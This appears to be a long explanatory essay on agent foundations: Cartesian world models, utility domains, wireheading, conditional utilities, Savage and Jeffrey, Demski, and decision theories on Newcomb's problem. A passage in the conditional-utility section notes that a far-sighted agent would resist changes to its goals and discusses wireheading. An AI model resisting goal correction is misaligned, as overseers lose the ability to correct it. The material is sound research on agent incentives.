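E[ Σ Uₜ(cₜ restricted to T, t) ], summed over t = 0, 1, 2, …

where E[…] is the expected value, Uₜ is the utility function of type T at step t, and the restriction removes everything from the context that the agent doesn't value.

The step number t determines how much the future counts. If utility is 0 at every step after the present one, the agent is "time-limited myopic", or short-sighted. If utility hardly changes from one step to the next, the agent is far-sighted. Suppose one button shows a game player a score of 1 now and 0 at the next step, and another shows 0 now and 3 at the next step. A short-sighted player presses the first button and a far-sighted one presses the second.

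If the definition of short-sightedness is read literally, a short-sighted agent that values only environment states is indifferent between all its actions. The context at step 0 contains the environment state and internal state from before the action, which no action can change. A short-sighted agent can therefore prefer one action to another only if it values actions or observations.

### A paperclip maximiser, a twitching robot and a weak will

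Xu and Hubinger's paperclip maximiser interacts with the world only through a computer. E contains every way the universe could be, O contains every image that a 1080 × 1920 monitor can show, and A contains every key press and mouse movement. The function execute describes what those actions do, and observe describes what appears on the screen, which sometimes reflects the rest of the world, for example through the news. The utility of a state e is the number of paperclips in it. A picture of a million paperclips on the screen doesn't increase this utility, but an agent that valued observations of paperclips would value the picture highly.

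No real machine could compute these functions, and Xu and Hubinger expect an actual agent to approximate them. The utility function also needs a discount. Without one, a plan that keeps one paperclip forever and a plan that keeps a million forever both have infinite total utility, so the agent has no reason to prefer the million.

Their robot "twitch-bot" is much simpler. It has two actions (twitching and not twitching), one empty observation and one empty internal state. Its utility function assigns 1 to twitching now and 0 to everything else, including later twitches. But it will twitch forever, because with only one internal state it has to do the same thing at every step.

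People with weak wills pursue their goals in some states of mind and act out of habit in others. Xu and Hubinger give them the type {E, I, A}. A shopper might value having savings in the bank when calm and the act of buying something when bored, so what the shopper values depends on their internal state.

This captures the shifting motives but not the conflict between them. A far-sighted agent adds up utility over all its future states of mind. If buying things when bored gives more utility than saving when calm, the calm shopper will try to become bored. Most people with this weakness instead try to prevent the spending, for example by leaving their bank card at home.

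### Two kinds of wireheading

Xu and Hubinger point out that the word "wireheading" covers behavior by two different kinds of agent. An agent that values its internal states might put wires in its brain. It might also build itself a virtual reality, since observations affect internal states. An agent that values observations might build a virtual reality too, but would typically have no reason to change its brain.

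Xu and Hubinger consider the word "wireheading" confused. Both agents are maximising exactly what they value, so neither has made a mistake by its own standards. The word is also hard to apply to twitch-bot, which, like the other two, gets all its utility from its own behaviour. It seems odd to say either that twitch-bot is wireheading or that it isn't.

A designer can still use the word when an agent doesn't match what the designer intended. If the designer wanted a finished house and the agent is satisfied with seeing one, as Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent is satisfied with what its delusion box shows it, then the agent has the wrong utility domain for the job.

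### Converting to and from an older model

Cartesian world models adapt the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which reinforcement learning researchers use for agents that cannot see the whole state of their environment. A POMDP has states, actions, observations, probabilities for transitions and observations, a reward function R and a discount factor γ. Xu and Hubinger removed the reward function and the discount factor, and added internal states.

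They call a POMDP and a Cartesian world model equivalent if some utility function makes the same agent optimal in both. Every POMDP has an equivalent Cartesian world model. The states, actions and observations carry over unchanged. The internal states are the agent's possible beliefs, each of which is a probability distribution over environment states, and orient is Bayes' rule, which revises a belief in light of an observation. The utility function has type {E, A}:

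U(e, a, t) = R(e, a) · γᵗ

The agent's expected total utility is then the expected total discounted reward, term by term, so the same behaviour maximises both. (Bayes' rule also needs to know the agent's last action, which orient does not receive, but the observation can include it.)

The keeper shows what such an internal state looks like. Suppose the bell is now fallible, ringing for 90 per cent of trains and also 5 per cent of the time when there is no train. The keeper starts with a belief of 0.1 that a train is coming. After a ring, this rises to

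0.1 × 0.9 / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 0.67

The converse fails. An agent in a POMDP maps beliefs to actions, and there are infinitely many beliefs because the probability of a train could be any number between 0 and 1. A Cartesian world model may have only two internal states. If equivalence requires both agents to map the same kind of thing to actions, no POMDP is equivalent to such a model.

Xu and Hubinger call this "basically a technicality", since it comes from the form of the definition and doesn't depend on what either agent can do. They suggest a looser definition that sorts the infinitely many beliefs into groups, one for each internal state, but leave the details open.

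With the level-crossing keeper's utilities (1 for an open road, 0 for a closed one, −100 for an open road with a train coming), raising the barrier is better whenever the probability of a train is below 1/101. Knowing whether the probability is below that threshold is therefore enough to choose an action, but not to learn from new evidence. Beliefs of 0.02 and 0.9 both call for lowering the barrier, but if the bell is then silent while the situation on the line stays the same, the first falls to 0.002 and the second only to 0.49. The keeper should now raise the barrier in the first case and keep it down in the second, but a keeper who had stored only that the probability was above 1/101 could not tell which to do.

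### Utility functions that depend on a condition

Some agents have to find out what to value. A robot might watch a person, infer what the person wants, and then pursue it. Xu and Hubinger describe this robot with a conditional utility function, which takes an item and returns another utility function, called the base utility function. For the robot, the item is an observation and the base utility function assigns numbers to environment states:

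O → (E × N → R)

Here N is the set of step numbers and R is the set of real numbers. In other designs the item is a state of the environment. For example, an agent might infer people's preferences from how they have arranged a room.

The agent knows only its internal state i, so it has to infer what the item was. It picks the item s with the highest probability given i and adopts the base utility function for s. Suppose a robot is 60 per cent sure that a person likes fresh air, which makes an open window worth 1, and 40 per cent sure that the person has hay fever, which makes it worth −10. A shut window is worth 0 either way. The average value of opening the window is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−10) = −3.4, so a robot that acted on this average would leave it shut. Under Xu and Hubinger's rule, the robot ignores the possibility of hay fever and opens the window. They accept the rule because it gives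 the agent less scope to gain by influencing what it learns, though the agent can still influence which possibility looks most probable.

It also matters which item the utility function depends on. Suppose a robot's owner sets its goal by holding up a red or a green card, and the robot remembers red. If the robot knows that its camera swaps the two colours and its goal depends on the environment, it will infer that the card was green. If its goal depends on its observation, it will still go by red. It would infer that it had observed green only if it knew that the swap happened between camera and memory instead. A robot whose goal depends on its internal state goes by red in every case, because it makes no inference.

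### Alice and the fourth dimension

A utility function can also depend on how the world works. Xu and Hubinger imagine Alice, who assigns utilities to three-dimensional states of the world and then discovers that space has four dimensions. Her utility function takes three-dimensional states as input, so applying it to a four-dimensional state is a type error. She might conclude that she has infinite utility because a four-dimensional world contains infinitely many three-dimensional ones, but that would require a rule for adding up their utilities, which she has never had.

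Xu and Hubinger suggest that the utilities Alice assigned to three-dimensional states were always conditional on her living in a three-dimensional world. Once she learns that she doesn't, she starts to think about what to value instead. An agent like this can survive an ontological crisis, the discovery that the things its goals refer to don't exist in the form it assumed.

The proposal gives a reason for Alice to stop using her old utility function, but it doesn't supply the new one. Either someone foresaw four-dimensional worlds and gave the conditional utility function an entry for them, or Alice has to work out the entry herself by a method the model doesn't describe. Hibbard's designers face a similar difficulty when they write a utility function before the agent has learned its model of the world.

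### One table, two readings

Xu and Hubinger themselves point out a further problem with conditional utility functions. A simpler version of the shopper illustrates it. This shopper values only actions, and how much they value each action depends on their state of mind.

| Internal state | Save | Shop |
|---|---|---|
| Calm | 2 | 0 |
| Bored | 0 | 5 |

Each row of this table is a utility function over actions, so the table can be read as a conditional utility function, which takes an internal state and returns one of these rows. Its type is I → (A → R). The table can also be read one cell at a time, as a function that takes an internal state and an action and returns a number. That function has type I × A → R, which makes it an ordinary utility function of type {I, A}. Any function f of the first type defines a function g of the second by g(i, a) = f(i)(a), and the same equation recovers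 f from g. The two functions contain the same information, and mathematicians treat them as the same object.

Xu and Hubinger do not think ordinary utility functions are safe, and they introduced conditional utility functions hoping to make agents safer. If the two kinds of function are the same object, having a conditional utility function cannot by itself make an agent safe.

In the shopper example, the difference lies in how the agent uses the table. A far-sighted agent that reads it by cells tries to become bored, because 5 is more than 2. A calm agent that reads it by rows uses only the top row, where shopping is worth 0, so it has no reason to become bored.

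The proposed repair would require a conditional agent to be certain of the item its utility function depends on, just as an agent in standard Bayesian reasoning assigns probability 1 to what it has observed. Such an agent sees nothing to gain from having had a different input, because it believes the input could not have been different. Xu and Hubinger offer this only as a sketch and write that they remain confused about its implications.

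A drawback of certainty is that a robot certain it saw a red card cannot later conclude that it misread a green one. Demski has argued that an agent should instead be able to learn at every level, since any level might contain errors. Xu and Hubinger reply that an agent will influence any input it can, so it must treat the input as fixed.

Certainty about the present input also doesn't settle what the agent does about the future. A calm, far-sighted shopper who uses only the top row will lock the bank card away, because tomorrow's bored shopper would score 0 by today's standards. This is sensible for a shopper, but the same reasoning leads a machine to resist any change to its goals, as with Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent. Xu and Hubinger therefore think that the base utility function also has to be short-sighted.

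### Savage and Jeffrey

Decision theorists were arguing about the utility domain decades before anyone wrote down a Cartesian world model. The two main positions come from the statistician Leonard Savage (1954) and the philosopher Richard Jeffrey (1965). In *Savage's Omelet*, Jeffrey discusses an example from Savage's book in which someone has broken five good eggs into a bowl, and you have to decide what to do with a sixth, which may be rotten. The utilities in brackets are for illustration.

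| Act | The egg is good | The egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | Six-egg omelette (10) | No omelette (0) |
| Break it into a saucer | Six-egg omelette, saucer to wash (9) | Five-egg omelette, saucer to wash (7) |
| Throw it away | Five-egg omelette, good egg wasted (7) | Five-egg omelette (8) |

Savage keeps three kinds of thing apart. States are the facts you can't control, here the condition of the egg. Outcomes are what you care about, and only they have utility. An act f is a function from states to outcomes, so it corresponds to a row of the table. Its expected utility is

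U(f) = Σ u(f(s)) · P(s), summed over the states s

If the egg has a 90 per cent chance of being good, the bowl is worth 9, the saucer 8.8 and the bin 7.1. Below 87.5 per cent, the saucer is better than the bowl. An act of this kind is a function, but it is not a decision function, because its input is a state the cook has not observed.

Savage proved that if your preferences between acts satisfy six axioms, you choose as if you were maximising expected utility, and only one set of probabilities fits your preferences. The proof requires you to have preferences over every possible act, where an act is any function from states to outcomes. With two states and six outcomes there are 36 acts, but the cook can perform only three of them. Some of the others are impossible, such as one that wastes a good egg when the egg is rotten.

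The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) points out that Savage's axioms are plausible only if each outcome includes everything that affects its value. Lemonade is better on a hot day, so the outcome has to be "lemonade in hot weather". But the theory then requires the agent to evaluate an act that produces lemonade in hot weather even when the weather is cold. Describing outcomes in more detail creates more of these impossible acts.

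Jeffrey attaches utility to propositions, which are statements that can be true or false, and he makes no separate category for acts. An act is a proposition that the agent can make true. The desirability of a proposition p is an average over the different ways p₁, p₂, … in which it could be true:

Des(p) = Σ Des(pᵢ) · P(pᵢ given p)

For "I break the egg into the bowl" this gives 10 × 0.9 + 0 × 0.1 = 9, as in Savage's theory, provided that the choice of act is no evidence about the egg. But "the egg is rotten" also has a desirability here, whereas in Savage's theory it has no utility because it is a state. If you think you are equally likely to use the bowl or the saucer, and are certain not to use the bin, its desirability is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 7 = 3.5. This rises to 7 as you make up your mind to use the saucer.

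In *Decision*, Jeffrey describes this as a naturalistic view of the decision-maker, because each point in the space of possibilities determines both what the agent chooses and what the rest of nature does. It also lets an agent value its own actions directly. Someone who would rather earn $1,000 than steal it assigns a higher desirability to the proposition that they earn it than to the proposition that they steal it.

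*Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* applies this contrast to embedded agents and proposes two requirements. The model should include every proposition the agent can consider, even those about itself, and exclude everything the agent thinks is impossible. Savage's theory fails both requirements because it separates acts from the things the agent has beliefs about and requires the agent to rank acts it knows are impossible. Jeffrey's theory can meet both requirements.

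Beliefs about oneself can cause problems, however. In an objection posted in reply, someone wakes on seven successive days, picks one of two envelopes, and then forgets the choice. One envelope contains $100. It is chosen at random on the first day, and after that it is always the one the person did not pick the day before. If the person assigns each envelope a probability of 0.5, they expect to win $350 over the week. But someone who cannot randomise and reasons identically every morning picks the same envelope each time, so they win on the first day at most, for an average of $50. Believing that the money is more likely to be in the other envelope doesn't help, because the person would then pick that one every day. The response to this objection is that the theory only has to represent the beliefs an agent does form, and that "today" needs a precise meaning before anyone can assign it a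 probability.

Joyce's *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision* sets out two better-known weaknesses of Jeffrey's theory. The theory does not separate what an act causes from what it is merely evidence for, and it does not determine a unique set of probabilities from an agent's preferences. The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved the theory's counterpart to Savage's theorem, and under its axioms the same preferences can fit two sets of probabilities that disagree about which of two events is more likely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests this lack of uniqueness may be a main reason economists have largely ignored the theory, since many of them recognise only the beliefs that preferences reveal. Joyce thinks we should not expect preferences alone to fix beliefs, and extra axioms about belief can restore uniqueness.

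The first weakness matters less if one separates the description of an agent's beliefs and desires from the rule for choosing. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* notes that several such rules, including causal ones, work within Jeffrey's framework.

### Demski's argument against utility as a function of worlds

Paperclip maximisers assign utility to complete states of the universe. Demski (2020), in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, calls the general form of this view "reductive utility" and divides it into three claims: an agent's beliefs are about possible physical configurations of the universe, or "worlds"; its preferences are a function from worlds to numbers; and a computer could calculate this function to any desired accuracy.

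Demski shows that the last claim excludes some simple preferences, even though an agent presumably has to calculate its utility in order to use it. Suppose you get 10 for pushing a button, on any day, and −10 if you never push it. A world is an infinite string of digits, with a 1 on the day you push the button and 0 on every other day. If a program is given the string of all zeros, it must stop at some point and print a number close to −10 to be of any use. By then it has read only finitely many digits, perhaps the first thousand. A string with its first 1 in place 1,001 begins with the same thousand digits, so the program prints the same number for it, although that string is worth 10. Every program fails in this way on some string, so none can calculate this utility function.

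One could conclude that such preferences are defective, and Wyeth and Hutter's continuity requirement does rule them out. Demski prefers to give up the worlds. In Jeffrey's theory, "I never push the button" is a proposition like any other, and the agent can assign it a value without examining an infinite string. There need not be any complete worlds at all, because it may always be possible to add further detail to a proposition. The values only have to fit together. For any propositions X and Y,

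U(X) = [U(X and Y) · P(X and Y) + U(X and not Y) · P(X and not Y)] / P(X)

In Demski's example, the agent assigns probability 1/4 to pushing the button on day 1, 1/8 to day 2, 1/16 to day 3 and so on, which leaves 1/2 for never pushing it. Its expected utility is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−10) = 0. Each day without a push makes it less likely that the agent will ever push.

| Days without a push | Probability of ever pushing | Expected utility |
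|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 | −3.3 |
| 2 | 1/5 | −6 |
| 3 | 1/9 | −7.8 |

Every entry takes only simple arithmetic to calculate, although no program can calculate the underlying function of worlds. Pushing the button is worth 10, so the agent pushes it at once.

Demski would go further and drop the utility function. The agent would instead keep a set of expectations and revise them in any way that does not make it too easy to exploit through a series of bets it is sure to lose. This approach comes from logical induction, a theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements before proving them. Demski admits that if waiting brings some benefit, the agent may put off pushing the button forever while always expecting to push it soon, and no finite amount of evidence would prove this expectation wrong.

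One response is to choose simpler worlds, such as "pushed at some point" and "never pushed". With only these two, the utility function is trivial to calculate, but they are too coarse to represent what the agent sees on a particular day. One could add a digit to the start of each string to record whether the button is ever pushed, but this would allow strings that describe no possible world, such as a 1 followed by only zeros.

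In a critical review published with *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, the reviewer questions whether anyone needs preferences that a computer can't calculate, given how much remains unknown about agents with simpler ones. The reviewer also doubts that Jeffrey's theory handles such uncomputable preferences as easily as the example suggests. Suppose someone picks a computer program at random and pushes the button on day n if the program halts after exactly n steps. A computer can calculate the probability of a push on any given day. But the probability of a push at some point is the probability that a random program ever halts, which no computer can calculate to any desired accuracy. The agent's expected utility is then uncomputable, just as the utility of a world was.

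The reviewer agrees with Demski that an agent should not have to define its goals in terms of fundamental physics, but argues that moving to propositions only hints at a solution. A full solution would have to specify the language of the propositions and how observations change their desirability, and then prove that the agent chooses well as a result. The agent can also keep its utility function by defining it over the things it already cares about and treating physics as a more detailed account of how those things behave. If Alice discovered a fourth dimension, she could then go on valuing her friends, and would learn only that they move about in a larger space than she had thought.

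## Newcomb's problem and six ways to evaluate a choice

An agent can usually ignore the difference between what an action causes and what it is evidence for, because most actions are evidence only for what they cause. Newcomb's problem is the standard example in which the difference matters. It is named after the physicist William Newcomb, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published the first discussion of it in 1969.

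An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one containing $1,000 and an opaque one containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A predictor who has been right 99 per cent of the time has already filled the boxes and left. She put the million in the opaque box if and only if she predicted that the agent would one-box. The agent cares only about money.

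| | Opaque box is full | Opaque box is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The argument for one-boxing is based on the predictor's record. If the agent one-boxes, the opaque box has a 99 per cent chance of being full, so the expected payoff is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. If the agent two-boxes, the expected payoff is 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

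Defenders of two-boxing compare the rows within each column. Let p be the probability that the opaque box is full. The agent's choice cannot move money in or out of the box, so p is the same for both choices. One-boxing is worth $1,000,000 × p, and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more, whatever p is.

With these payoffs, the first argument favours one-boxing whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05 per cent of the time, so these arguments can conflict even when she is far from perfect.

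### Transparent boxes and a twin

In one variant, both boxes are transparent, so the agent sees whether the million is there before choosing. The predictor put it there if and only if she predicted that the agent would one-box on seeing it.

Another variant is the prisoner's dilemma against a twin. The agent and an opponent with identical source code each choose to cooperate or defect, without communicating. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) gives a version in which each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. These are the payoffs in the table above, with the twin's choice in place of the prediction. The agent knows that the twin runs the same code, but can find out what the code does only by deciding.

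### The prediction depends on the decision function

MacDermott and colleagues draw Newcomb's problem as a graph with three ordinary variables: the agent's action D, the prediction P and the agent's utility U. Both D and P have arrows into U. There is no arrow between D and P, because the action comes too late to cause the prediction, and changing the prediction would not change what the agent does. They are connected through the agent's decision function, D̃:

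D ← D̃ → P̃ → P

D̃ determines the action. It also influences P̃, the mechanism variable that represents how the predictor arrives at her prediction.

The transparent version adds an arrow from P to D, because the agent now sees the result of the prediction. If the prediction also depended directly on the action, the arrows would form a loop, which a causal graph cannot contain. The loop reflects a real contradiction. Suppose the predictor tries to predict whether the agent will one-box, and the agent's decision function is "take one box if the million is missing and both if it is there". Every prediction the predictor acts on will be wrong, so she can't be 99 per cent accurate. She can avoid this by predicting how the agent would respond to a full box, because that response is set by the decision function and does not depend on what she puts in the box.

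The twin dilemma has two possible graphs. In the physical graph, the shared source code is a common cause of the agent's decision function and the twin's, so changing the program in one machine doesn't affect the other. In the logical graph, changing the agent's decision function changes what the code computes wherever it runs, so an arrow goes from the agent's decision function to the twin's.

### Three calculations

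Evidential decision theory, which grew out of Jeffrey's work, conditions on the action. The agent picks the action d with the highest value of

E[U given D = d and the observations]

An evidential decision theory agent treats its own action as evidence about the world. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxing is evidence that the agent has a one-boxing decision function, which is evidence that the box is full. One-boxing therefore has an expected value of $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000, so the agent one-boxes.

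Causal decision theory intervenes on the action:

E[U given do(D = d) and the observations]

The intervention removes the arrow from D̃ to D, so the action carries no information about the prediction. The agent therefore takes both boxes to get the extra $1,000.

Functional decision theory intervenes on the decision function, in a graph that includes logical dependence:

E[U given do(D̃ = d̃)]

Here d̃ is a candidate decision function. Both the action and the prediction lie downstream of D̃, so the intervention changes both. The options are again worth $990,000 and $11,000, and the agent one-boxes.

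### Six theories

Functional theory differs from causal theory in what it counts as a cause and in what the agent chooses. MacDermott and colleagues separate these differences into two axes, which together give six theories. On the first axis, a theory is evidential if it conditions on the choice, causal if it intervenes in a physical graph, and functional if it intervenes in a logical graph. On the second, an "updateful" theory selects an action given the agent's observations, while an "updateless" theory selects a decision function without taking those observations into account.

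| Theory | What the agent maximises | Newcomb | Transparent boxes | Twin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | E[U given D, observations] | one box | both boxes | cooperate |
| Causal | E[U given do(D), observations] | both boxes | both boxes | defect |
| Updateful functional | E[U given do(D), observations], logical graph | one box | both boxes | cooperate |
| Updateless evidential | E[U given D̃] | one box | one box | cooperate |
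| Updateless causal | E[U given do(D̃)] | one box | one box | defect |
| Functional | E[U given do(D̃)], logical graph | one box | one box | cooperate |

In the transparent version, all three updateful agents take both boxes. An agent that has seen the million already knows P, so its action gives it no further evidence about the prediction. The agent then compares actions only by their direct effect on the payoff, and taking both boxes pays $1,000 more.

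Agents of this kind rarely see the million, however. The predictor foresees that they would take both boxes and leaves the second one empty 99 per cent of the time, so on average they get

0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

The updateless agents one-box if they see the million and take the $1,000 if they don't. On average they get

0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010

An evidential or causal agent would therefore commit in advance, given the chance, to one-boxing if it sees a full box. An updateless agent acts as if it had made this commitment. Whether this makes it rational to leave $1,000 in plain view is disputed. The disagreement is over whether an agent should ever disregard what it has observed.

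In the original problem, the agent observes nothing before choosing, so causal theory and its updateless version differ only in where they intervene. The causal agent intervenes on D, which has no effect on the prediction. The updateless causal agent intervenes on D̃, which the predictor has studied, so the intervention changes the prediction through ordinary physical causes, which is enough to make the agent one-box.

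The same agent defects against its twin because, in the physical graph, changing its own decision function doesn't change the twin's, and defecting pays $1,000 more whatever the twin does. A functional agent cooperates because its logical graph has an arrow from its decision function to the twin's. An evidential agent also cooperates, but only because its own cooperation is evidence that the twin will cooperate.

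Updateful functional theory is the least familiar of the six, and MacDermott and colleagues know of no earlier version. It needs a graph in which the arrow between D̃ and D is reversed, so that choosing an action logically affects the decision function, which in turn affects the prediction or the twin. Its row in the table is the same as the evidential one.

### Why functional theory is not evidential theory

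The table gives no reason to prefer functional theory to updateless evidential theory, because their rows are also identical. Yudkowsky and Soares argue for functional theory mainly by comparing it with ordinary evidential theory, which they think takes too many correlations into account.

Yudkowsky and Soares define a functional agent as one that treats its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks which output would have the best results. When it imagines a different output, it also imagines a change in everything that depends on the function, including accurate predictions of it. They call this relation "subjunctive dependence". For example, two calculators on opposite sides of the world will both show 7336 when someone enters 6288 + 1048, because they compute the same function, although neither affects the other. If both calculators happen to be pink, their colours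 are merely correlated, because the other would still be pink if the owner of one had bought a green calculator instead.

The traditional example of a misleading correlation is the smoking lesion. In an imaginary world, smoking is harmless, but a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer. An evidential agent refuses to smoke, because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion. A functional agent smokes, because the cancer does not depend on its decision function. Yudkowsky and Soares use this example for its historical importance but consider it badly confused. If everyone followed evidential theory, nobody would smoke, and the correlation between smoking and cancer would not exist.

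They have a better example in a blackmail problem. An agent hears a rumour that its house has termites, which would cost it $1,000,000. An honest and perfect predictor finds out whether the rumour is true. She sends a letter asking for $1,000 if exactly one of these statements is true:

- There are no termites, and the agent will pay on receiving the letter.
- There are termites, and the agent will not pay on receiving the letter.

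An evidential agent that reads all this in the letter reasons that paying would mean its house has no termites and refusing would mean it has them, so it pays. But paying does not affect whether its house has termites. If one house in a hundred has them, an agent that pays loses an average of 0.01 × $1,000,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $10,990, while one that refuses loses an average of $10,000. Causal and functional agents both refuse.

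An updateless evidential agent also refuses to pay, because before any letter arrives, having a decision function that leads it to pay is no evidence about termites. MacDermott and colleagues find that updateless evidential theory seems to differ from functional theory only in problems that may not be well defined, such as the smoking lesion. They conclude that it is probably an adequate substitute. That would be convenient, because the updateless theory avoids the main difficulty with functional theory.

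### What would a logical intervention be?

MacDermott and colleagues compare how an agent could learn the probabilities that each theory needs. For evidential theory, it can watch similar agents face the same problem and record what they do and what they get. For causal theory, it can run a randomised trial that assigns agents actions the predictor could not have foreseen. For updateless causal theory, the trial would assign decision functions instead of actions.

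No one has described a corresponding experiment for functional theory. Such an experiment would have to change what a piece of code computes in every machine that runs it. MacDermott and colleagues call this an epistemic problem, because no one can say, even in principle, how a functional agent could learn what it needs to know.

It also isn't clear what such an intervention would mean. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (Topper, 2020) explains the difficulty using a decision function f that returns b in situation x. To evaluate the alternative c, the agent must ask what would happen if f(x) were c. But f is a fixed function, so f(x) = c is as impossible as 6288 + 1048 = 3159.

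Yudkowsky and Soares first write their theory with an operator called "true", which would revise an agent's beliefs to fit a scenario where some logical statement holds. They don't know how to define this operator, so their working version assumes that the agent already has a graph showing what depends on its decision function. They describe how to derive such a graph from observation as perhaps the largest open problem for the theory. They consider this a technical difficulty, since mathematicians reason comfortably about unproved statements that may turn out to be false. The comparison is only partly helpful, because an agent that is sure what it will do still has to evaluate the alternatives, while a mathematician who has disproved a statement no longer needs to know what would happen if it were true.

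*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) examines two ways of defining logical interventions. One uses graphs and requires a method for finding every instance of the agent's algorithm in a world made of molecules, even if another machine runs the algorithm in a different programming language. Finding exact copies would not be enough, because an opponent that does what the agent does 80 per cent of the time and the opposite otherwise is not a copy, but its behaviour still depends on the agent's algorithm.

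The other approach uses proofs. It represents the agent as a program A and the environment, which contains the agent, as a program E that computes the outcome. The method goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome and each option, it looks for a proof of the statement

if A returns this option, then E returns this outcome

and it selects the first option for which a proof exists. In the twin dilemma, the best outcome for the agent is to defect while the twin cooperates, but neither option provably leads there. The next best is mutual cooperation, which provably follows from cooperating, so the method selects "cooperate". It doesn't need a separate search for copies, because the proof does that work. No computer can carry out the method in general, since it requires knowing whether a proof exists, but Soares and Fallenstein intend it only as a definition of the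 best choice.

The definition fails because, in ordinary logic, a false statement implies everything. Consider a program that always returns "low" in an environment where "high" is worth 3, "medium" 2 and "low" 1. One can prove that the program never returns "medium", so one can also prove that if it returns "medium", the outcome is 3. The method may therefore identify "medium" as the program's best option.

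This cannot happen when the method evaluates its own choice. If it could prove that it would not select some option, it could also prove that this option leads to the best outcome. It would then select that option, contradicting the first proof. But this still leaves unexplained what it would mean for the "low" program to return "high". The method also needs certainty about outcomes, so it doesn't apply where chance affects them.

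Even where the method works, it can give strange results. Suppose two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the total is at most 10, each receives their own number in dollars, and otherwise both get nothing. One player uses this method and can predict people perfectly. The other is a person who knows this and may therefore write 9. The predictor foresees this and writes 1, so it ends up with less money because it is better at predicting.

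Soares and Fallenstein leave open whether a satisfactory account of these hypotheticals exists at all.

### The case for taking both boxes

One-boxers usually leave with a million dollars, and two-boxers usually leave with a thousand. Critics of causal theory therefore ask, "If you're so rational, why ain'cha rich?" Causal theorists reply that the predictor determined who would be rich before anyone chose. A one-boxer with a million could have had $1,001,000 by taking both boxes, and a two-boxer with $1,000 took all the money there was. The one-boxer had better options but did not make a better choice. Someone can always reward a bad method of choosing, for example by giving a million dollars to everyone who picks whichever option comes first in the alphabet.

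Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the alphabet example rewards agents for how they decide, whereas Newcomb's predictor rewards them only for the choice it predicts. Anyone who predictably takes one box gets the million, whatever their reasons. Yudkowsky and Soares also object to the argument that two-boxing pays $1,000 more in each column. That argument changes the action but keeps the prediction fixed, as causal theorists do when they compare actions. If the prediction changes too, one-boxing pays more. This objection shows that the argument isn't neutral between the theories, but it won't persuade causal theorists, who think it is correct to keep the prediction fixed because it has already been made.

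Causal agents would want to commit to one-boxing if they could do so before the prediction. Yudkowsky and Soares count this against causal theory, since a correct theory should recommend its own use. Some causal theorists, including Joyce, accept that rational advice can change over time, since only a commitment made before the prediction causes the million to be in the box.

Neal (2026) gives the most recent full defence of causal theory in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*. Neal blames the lack of agreement on the unrealistic predictors in the usual story and describes predictors that could exist today. They examine a participant briefly, perhaps look up age, place of birth and grades, and rely on statistical patterns. The participant has plenty of time to think after the boxes are filled. Neal argues that taking both boxes is clearly right in this case.

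Suppose a predictor who goes by birthplace is right 60 per cent of the time. By evidential reasoning, one-boxing is worth $600,000 and two-boxing $401,000, so an evidential agent gives up $1,000 because of what the predictor inferred from its birthplace. This is a good argument against evidential theory but a weaker one against functional theory, because the predictor does not model the agent's decision function. The case is therefore more like the smoking lesion than the twin case, and a functional agent would probably take both boxes.

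Neal argues that a nearly perfect predictor would have to simulate the participant's thoughts. If the simulation is conscious, participants cannot tell whether they are real or simulated. Suppose a participant thinks both are equally likely and cares about the money that the real participant receives. If the participant is simulated, one-boxing causes the predictor to fill the box, for an expected gain of 0.5 × $1,000,000 = $500,000. If the participant is real, two-boxing gains an extra $1,000, for an expected gain of 0.5 × $1,000 = $500. A causal agent will therefore one-box. This result assumes that a simulation has experiences just like a real person's. If that is true, causal and functional theory agree about nearly perfect predictors, the case where one-boxing seems most attractive.

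Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, criticises both sides for claiming victory without defining what it means for a theory to perform well. Sjölander proposes measuring how well a population would do if someone imposed a theory on all its members, for example through education. Under certain assumptions, a new "personal decision theory", in which agents maximise their estimate of what they personally would get from each act, is optimal by this measure. In Newcomb's problem, though, the results depend on when people are taught. If the predictor examines people after they are taught, those who learned to one-box will become rich. If they are taught after she has filled the boxes, those who learned to two-box will each get $1,000 more than they would have otherwise.

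### What reinforcement learning settles on

Many reinforcement learning systems estimate the reward that follows each action and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), studied what such systems learn when rewards depend on the system's decision function as well as its actions. In their example, a self-driving car may do well by driving carefully in a trial where other drivers don't know which style it is using that day. Once they know that this type of car is always careful, they may cut in front of it.

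In their version of Newcomb's problem, the agent one-boxes with probability p, and the predictor responds to this probability. One-boxing has an average reward of 10p and two-boxing 10p + 5. The average reward overall is

p × 10p + (1 − p) × (10p + 5) = 5 + 5p

so the best decision function always one-boxes and gets 10. But whatever p is, the system's records show that two-boxing pays 5 more, so the system shifts towards two-boxing until it gets only 5.

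Bell and colleagues prove that a system can settle only on a "ratifiable" decision function if its estimates become accurate and it ends up almost always choosing the action with the highest estimate. A decision function is ratifiable if every action the system takes under it is the best available, given how the environment responds to that function. Always one-boxing is not ratifiable, because an agent known to one-box would get 15 by taking both boxes. A system that stops trying other actions only has to satisfy a weaker condition, and could keep one-boxing because it never discovers that taking both would get it more.

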